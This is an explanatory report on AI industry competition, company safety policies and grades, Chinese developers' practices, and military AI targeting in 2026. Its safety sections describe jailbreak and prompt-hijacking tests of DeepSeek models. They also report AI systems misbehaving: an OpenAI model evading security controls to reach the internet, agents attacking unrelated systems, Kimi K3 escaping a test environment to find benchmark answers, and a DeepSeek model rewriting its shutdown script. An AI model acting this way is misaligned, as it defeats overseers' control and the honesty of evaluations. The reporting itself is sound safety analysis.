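A company that has promised to stop under certain conditions, whatever its rivals do, can less easily justify loosening its policy by pointing to a less careful competitor. Anthropic had made such a promise in the first version of its policy, where it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

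Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment when it released version 3.0 on 24 February. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and which the company still listed as current on 2 December, gives the full reasoning. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what it expected competitors to do.

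Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against helping novices make chemical or biological weapons, whatever other companies do. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that thieves, insiders and the models themselves will not cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

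Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The promises apply to models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

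Anthropic does not promise to delay if a competitor is equally capable and less careful, though it "would strongly consider" a pause. Instead, it has added requirements for how such decisions are approved and explained. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report that makes the argument. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer can approve it. The report must explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how much the comparison affected the decision. These requirements make the reasoning easier to challenge, but Anthropic still makes all three judgements that Williams and colleagues consider difficult.

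Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new reasoning. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on the forum LessWrong, someone at Anthropic conceded that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter replied that employees had told them more than a dozen times that it had. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it judged reasonable itself. Mowshowitz still preferred withdrawing the commitment openly to breaking it quietly later.

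The withdrawal also has a drawback that Anthropic's argument omits. In the race models, a promise of caution slows competitors only if they believe it will be kept. Anthropic withdrew its promise after less than two and a half years, before anything had tested it, so other companies now have good reason to doubt the next one.

### Offers to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, people at the leading AI companies were asking for a way to slow down without falling behind. In July, senior employees at several of these companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

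In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He also cited a recent attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Under his plan, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Only the access for evaluators was unconditional. Amodei argued that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

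Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Their leaders had agreed on a direction, but there was no common limit that an evaluator could check. How to check such a limit is a separate problem, and it is harder between rival states.

Anthropic and OpenAI then slowed some work without waiting for an agreement. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model evaded security controls to gain unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that the company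 was moving more than 100 additional employees into safety and security work. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

These delays are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down unless its rivals do, but they are weak evidence about longer delays. Each company knew that a main competitor was also worried, and one morning's share price cannot show how many customers a company would lose by delaying for six months. Anthropic's other measure is even smaller. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants such a wait to last perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The difference between 14 and 60 days gives some idea of how much caution Anthropic is willing to exercise alone.

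Amodei also believes that competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is a chief executive's account of his own company's success, but it identifies a plausible way for good practice to spread without a law. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that such a company also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes that admission as a reason to reject the strategy. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race as well as to be safer, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

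### The antitrust dispute

If companies agreed to slow down together, none would have to go first, but the agreement may be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies that stop competing can leave customers with worse products or higher prices.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. Huamani reported that they argue the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of a subscription. Their evidence includes the July statement and the public replies to Amodei on 12 September from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

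The plaintiffs object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. In their view, Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful if Anthropic decided on it alone, but would be unlawful if it had agreed on the delay with OpenAI. A company afraid of falling behind would want its competitors to agree to slow down too, and the plaintiffs' distinction rules that out.

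Amodei had anticipated the difficulty in his essay and asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government would not necessarily have to join. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for a waiver or a law before starting work.

The two positions are compatible for some measures. A company can admit evaluators, publish its test results and announce its own waiting period without a competitor's cooperation. Limits on the pace of development that bind several companies require coordination, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Published promises that depend on what rivals do, such as those in Anthropic's policy, are harder to classify because each company writes its own, but together they could have much the same effect as an agreement.

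Congress could grant an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, because the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. A law that set the same waiting period for every developer would avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying it rather than making a deal with each other. When the chief executives called for regulation in September, Trump rejected that too.

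## Do less constrained AI companies neglect safety?

Some less constrained AI companies do neglect safety, but a company's home country is a poor guide to which ones. Chinese developers publish less about safety than the leading American companies, and US government testers found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones. But in the widest comparison of company practice, an American and a French company failed alongside DeepSeek. Two Chinese developers also adopted precautions against misuse of their open-weight models in late 2026.

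Researchers can study what a company does, such as which tests it runs and whom it allows to check them, or they can test how its models respond to misuse. The two approaches may give different results.

### Grades for nine companies

The broadest study of company practice is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff gathered public documents, news reports, benchmark results and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to grade points (an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0) and averaged them.

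| Company | Home | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
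| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is nearly twice as large, even though both are subject to American law. Mistral is in last place, although the EU, where it is based, has the strictest AI law of the three regions. Neither result would be likely if weak domestic rules were the main cause of weak safety practice.

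The three companies with an F overall failed for different reasons. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points. Mistral had no published safety framework and did badly on safety benchmarks, and its leaders played down the risks of frontier AI. DeepSeek had no published framework either, though it has since released one.

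The gap between American and Chinese companies varies by domain. All three Chinese companies failed "risk assessment", which covers whether companies test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders test before release. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use and how well a model's safeguards survive retraining by users. The letter grades in that domain average about 1.5 for the American companies and 1.4 for the Chinese ones on the institute's scale, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better than Meta.

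That near-tie probably makes the Chinese companies look better than they are. Reviewers marked down OpenAI over a wrongful-death lawsuit and Meta over a $375 million jury verdict in a child-safety case. American companies' failures are more likely to become public because they have many users who can sue and journalists report on the lawsuits. Alibaba Cloud's grade has firmer support because its benchmark results were better than reviewers had expected.

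The leaders also have serious gaps. No company had measured its flagship model's uplift in a controlled trial with people. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No company scored above D+ for preparing for extreme risks from future systems, and the four highest-scoring companies had all weakened earlier pledges to pause.

### What silence does to a score

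The four companies that did not return the survey also have the lowest scores. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, or the experts may have given low grades because they had little to read. The institute accepts that it cannot easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful.

Companies score higher on some indicators if they cooperate with the institute itself. One indicator is whether a company returned the survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. These are two of ten indicators in one of six domains, so they cannot explain the large gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

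The research firm SemiAnalysis found published, model-specific safety results for only 31 of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those results were available by launch day. The count has no American comparison group. The companies also averaged about 95 releases each, so many were probably minor variants that few developers anywhere would document separately.

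A former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* that American developers test rigorously and publish extensively while Chinese developers "do neither". The claim about Chinese developers is too strong. DIGITIMES relays a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said Chinese companies keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence because the authorities are watchful about threats from AI, whereas American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money.

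Governments have added to the shortage of information. The same former official recalled that CAISI, the US testing centre, examined DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results then "languish[ed] internally". Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began work in 2023 but did not publish a separate assessment of a Chinese model until July 2026.

Safety tests can protect a developer's users equally well whether they are private or public, but private tests don't reassure its competitors. A country that wants to be trusted on AI safety is therefore worse off when its companies don't disclose their tests, even if those companies are careful.

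### Tests of the models

In its most direct comparison of safeguards, in 2025, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, through 19 benchmarks. Part of the evaluation tested for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the Chinese models were also far more vulnerable to jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions.

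A gap that wide is hard to dismiss, but CAISI had an interest in the result. The evaluation also scored cost and popularity, which bear more on American exports than on safety. When NIST published it, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The findings are also old for this field, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested.

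CAISI's newer published work focuses more on capability. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July it worked with UK AISI to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The two institutes used ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking through it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average ExploitBench score for American models in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

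| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. The network had no defenders, so the test overstates what these models could do against a well-run company.

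Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That is a clear weakness, but the study cannot show that American safeguards are better, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. It does show that Moonshot could have protected Kimi K3 better, and that the model was less dangerous than its American rivals would be without protection. A developer that trails the frontier can use weaker safeguards for a while without serious consequences, but Moonshot's next model, three months later, was much better at hacking.

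Chinese organisations run their own safety tests. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, tested whether a DeepSeek model would resist being switched off. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Those filters run on the provider's servers, so people who download the model do not get them. The test compared two versions of one company's system, so it does not show whether an American model would have done better. Concordia also has a stake in the subject because it co-wrote a risk management framework that it wants developers to use.

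The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory compared about 20 Chinese and Western models in 2025. The newsletter Import AI noted that the laboratory's choice of risks and its findings closely matched those of Western laboratories. Chinese researchers evidently know about the dangers that concern their American counterparts, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the safety work that Chinese companies leave out.

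### What Chinese rules require

Chinese developers are less constrained on some risks but not on others. China's binding rules concentrate on content and information security. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A 2024 technical document on how to do the assessment calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, and leaks of trade secrets.

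Other duties under Chinese law are closer to what Western safety advocates want. The law requires labels on AI-generated content and reports of serious incidents, and reviewers praised both requirements in the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

China relies mainly on guidance for the most extreme risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems, but it is not binding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and be more open about safety. One of the Index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

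American developers have almost the opposite duties. They don't need federal approval for what their chatbots say about politics, but state laws on frontier AI and, if they sell in Europe, the EU AI Act require them to account for severe risks. When the Index closed in June 2026, five of its nine companies had published a safety framework, and all five were American or American-owned.

Chinese developers do work on the risks that their regulators care about. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST. The censorship is strongest in the language that matters most to the authorities, but it is not complete. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions to models for the testing company Vals AI and found that some Chinese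 models criticised the government. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

Chinese authorities are now looking beyond content. In July 2026, they began building a safety benchmark that covers data leaks and false answers, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. That summer, CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, also invited companies to register their models for safety assessments and planned to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Registration is voluntary, so the most careless companies can avoid assessment.

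### Moonshot removes hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot deliberately made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking while preparing to publish its weights. The company had built the model by giving Kimi K3 much more training, and noticed that its ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during that training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage, when the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

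Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained on all the data. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. The full version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3%.

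The reduction is modest. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but anyone can now download a model that succeeds at four out of five of these attacks. Maier also points out that outsiders cannot check Moonshot's comparison with closed models, which used Moonshot's own test. The unreduced version is not public either, so nobody else can measure the removal's effect.

Still, the cut from 90.5% to 81% put Kimi K3.1 Pro below another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not using an open release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. The company added that its model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that defenders need capable models to check old code.

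The precaution also did not make the model uncompetitive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. A company that claims it cannot stay competitive if it adopts any safeguard its rivals lack would have to explain how Moonshot did so.

Moonshot may have had mixed motives. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the announcement to growing fear of AI-powered attacks. Moonshot also had good reason to appear responsible, because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The missing training data reduces the model's hacking ability regardless of the motive.

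### DeepSeek publishes a policy

DeepSeek followed on 3 December with a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four areas listed in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones:

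| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Risk analysis, mitigation, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | All risks shown to be well below DeepSeek's red lines, plus committee approval |

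The most useful part is that publishing a model's weights requires a separate decision from offering the model online. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek will test the model without its server-side filters. This directly addresses the problem in Concordia's shutdown test, which had come out about a week earlier.

The tiers have the same weakness as the American policies that loosen in response to a competitor. Suppose DeepSeek has a model in tier L2 for cyberattacks, and Moonshot then publishes a stronger one. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs fewer checks, even though the model itself hasn't changed. If Moonshot uses DeepSeek's models as its baseline, each company's release can make the next one easier to justify.

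DeepSeek also evaluates the safety of its own models. It relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models, ChinaTechNews reports. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu Xiaojie (刘, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that outside experts join only when needed. However, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. Its next major open-weight release will be the first chance to see whether the policy changes what the company does.

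### Other explanations for weak practice

Since nationality explains so little, differences in money and computing power may help explain why some companies are more careful than others. Chinese laboratories can't get as many advanced chips as they want, and they make up for the shortage partly by having engineers adapt models to Chinese-made chips, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Those engineers are not available for safety testing. But xAI and Meta have enormous computing resources and still scored well below Anthropic, so scarcity can explain only part of the difference.

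Late entry fits the grades better. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, the three companies that failed, were all founded in 2023. A newcomer has to catch up and has had less time to build a safety team. In most race models, a competitor in a weak position takes fewer precautions. In China, the whole industry started late. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, the US restricted chip exports in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and Chinese laboratories then scrambled to respond, many by building on Meta's open models. But age does not fully explain the grades either, since Anthropic is only two years older than the three that failed, and Moonshot was also founded in 2023.

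A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter requests, ban customers or correct mistakes after launch, as it could if it ran the model only on its own servers. It can only change the model before release, as Moonshot did, or hold it back. Open-weight developers may therefore look careless on a checklist written for closed models. But they also accept a risk by choosing to publish, and they are responsible for that choice.

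The last explanation is that some companies treat safety as legal compliance. The Index's reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's ratings to Chinese regulation, and one described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". This would explain why such companies have detailed controls on political content but publish few tests for biological or cyber risks.

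Nine companies are too few to separate these causes, especially since the three Chinese companies share most of them, but the cause matters for policy. If a company neglects testing because it lacks resources, tighter chip controls would not help and might make the neglect worse. If Chinese developers mainly do what their government requires, a binding Chinese rule on testing for dangerous capabilities could change the whole industry's practice faster than pressure on each company.

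## Do less constrained militaries neglect safeguards?

Public evidence does not show that authoritarian militaries are more careless with AI than democratic ones. The best-documented failure of targeting safeguards in 2026 was American, and the United States has been loosening some of its rules. But American failures reach the press and Congress, while China publishes little about its weapons and has not fought a major war since 1979.

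An armed force can have strict rules and ignore them, or test its weapons thoroughly under rules it never publishes. Written rules, actual testing and the record in combat therefore have to be assessed separately, and no country provides good evidence on all three.

| Country | Written rules | Testing and review in practice | Record in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed public directive | Procedure is public, results mostly secret | Iran, 2026: official statements, leaks and outside investigations |
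| China | General diplomatic positions | Journal articles and purchasing records | None with modern AI |
| Russia | General concept from 2022 | Occasional admissions of failure | Ukraine: mostly described by the enemy |
| Israel | Few details public | Secret | Gaza: testimony from officers, which the army disputes |
| Ukraine | Few details public | Some accounts from manufacturers and units | Extensive use of partly autonomous drones |

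### The American directive

The main US rule is the Pentagon's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon that then picks targets itself. The Pentagon blurred this point when it told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

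Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Developers also have to test them under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to disrupt them. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, summarised the aims as ensuring that the weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow operators to stop them and resist enemy manipulation.

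The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships are exempt, and the 2023 revision extended this exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people, according to Breaking Defense. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, concluded that the revision seemed designed to make such weapons easier to field. Some loosening therefore began under President Biden, before the policies of 2026.

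It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive, because outsiders can read the procedure but cannot count the weapons that passed, failed or received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming".

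The directive also leaves out much of the military's AI. It governs weapons, but software that recommends targets to a human officer is a planning tool. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. The targeting software that the United States used against Iran in 2026 is part of such a chain, so even perfect compliance with the directive would not have determined how carefully officers had to check its suggestions.

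### Safeguards after the 2026 strategy

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the United States an "AI-first" fighting force. One project, Swarm Forge, is meant to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, according to Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"*. Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that a system does not do what its makers intend. The Pentagon also began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

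On 5 June, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum's stated purpose includes "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", though an annual review could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them. Ninety days is also a short time to work out how a change in testing would affect weapons still in development.

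Gallego's objections were mostly about American interests. A hastily approved weapon could fire on US troops, or an enemy might trick it into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended a narrower revision to clarify terms that officials and commentators often confuse. Some members of Congress wanted to set limits by law, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee approved rules on both that summer.

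The Pentagon has been reorganising to use more of these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and by early December an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The clearest cut to a safeguard came when Hegseth shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction in 2022. This had little to do with autonomous weapons. Wes Bryant, who worked at the center, told AP (2026) that the cuts stopped it from updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

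### Chinese and Russian positions

China told other governments in a 2021 position paper that people must keep control of weapons that use AI. That is a diplomatic commitment, and a Chinese officer could not use it to decide whether a new drone has had enough testing. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09.

Chinese military writing gives a better idea of what specialists worry about. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. In them, specialists described shortages of good military data, weak sensors and networks, and difficulties with testing. They also feared that commanders could not trust systems whose reasoning they did not understand, that an enemy could deceive those systems, and that AI could escalate a crisis by accident.

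These are much the same worries that American officers have, so it is hard to argue that Chinese strategists are indifferent to unreliable AI. But researchers who write about a problem do not decide whether a weapon enters service, and they may be hoping for money to solve it. CSET's earlier *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment, for uses such as intelligence analysis, maintenance and autonomous vehicles. Contracts are better evidence than articles of what the armed forces want, but these do not show what tests the equipment had to pass after delivery.

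The Chinese Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army could improve or weaken safety. Leaders who fear disobedience should dislike a weapon that might attack without orders. But they may also distrust junior officers and prefer a machine that carries out central instructions exactly, a possibility Elsa Kania raised in *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study of Chinese military AI. The desire for central control gives Chinese leaders a reason to want predictable weapons, but no clear reason to leave decisions to the officers closest to the fighting.

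Russia adopted a general concept for military AI in 2022. Its diplomats accept that people should control weapons but want each state to choose how. Their examples of control include limiting the types of target, restricting how long a weapon operates and being able to switch it off, all of which overlap with the American requirements. But Russia lacks a public procedure that names the officials who must approve a weapon and the tests it must pass first.

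One Russian system did reach the battlefield before it was ready. In 2018, researchers from a defence ministry institute reported that the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle, had repeatedly lost contact with its operators in Syria, twice for up to an hour and a half. The case shows that the Russian military was willing to use an unreliable robot in combat, although the Uran-9 was not an AI weapon. Russian specialists did, however, record the faults and describe them to colleagues.

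### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed the campaign relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The data company Palantir supplies Maven, which combines images, intelligence reports and other information.

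*US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude within Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the same period. These figures make clear that AI was part of routine planning on a large scale, though they do not prove that Claude proposed every target that was hit.

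Kane and Chaudhry add that the Maven programme now reports a pace of 5,000 targets in a day. If one officer spent ten minutes checking each target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 14 people on twelve-hour shifts. Checking 5,000 would take about 70 people. A large military could supply that many, but only if it has trained them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a career and that even in 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

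Those checks matter because the software makes mistakes. In Army exercises, Maven correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, far less often than people did, according to an article that ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reposted. The exercises took place before the Iran campaign, so the current version may be better.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. AP reports that the monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the military's own investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, but President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

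The building once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which converted it into a school more than a decade ago. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. But the analyst recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, as 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) noted in a letter demanding the investigation's findings. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entries, and is years overdue for replacement.

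Other safeguards could still have caught the mistake. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* explains that officers are supposed to check old intelligence against newer satellite data. The targeting platform also displayed warnings to re-verify outdated information. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Commanders can also order an extra check of the intelligence behind a target, but US doctrine makes this optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

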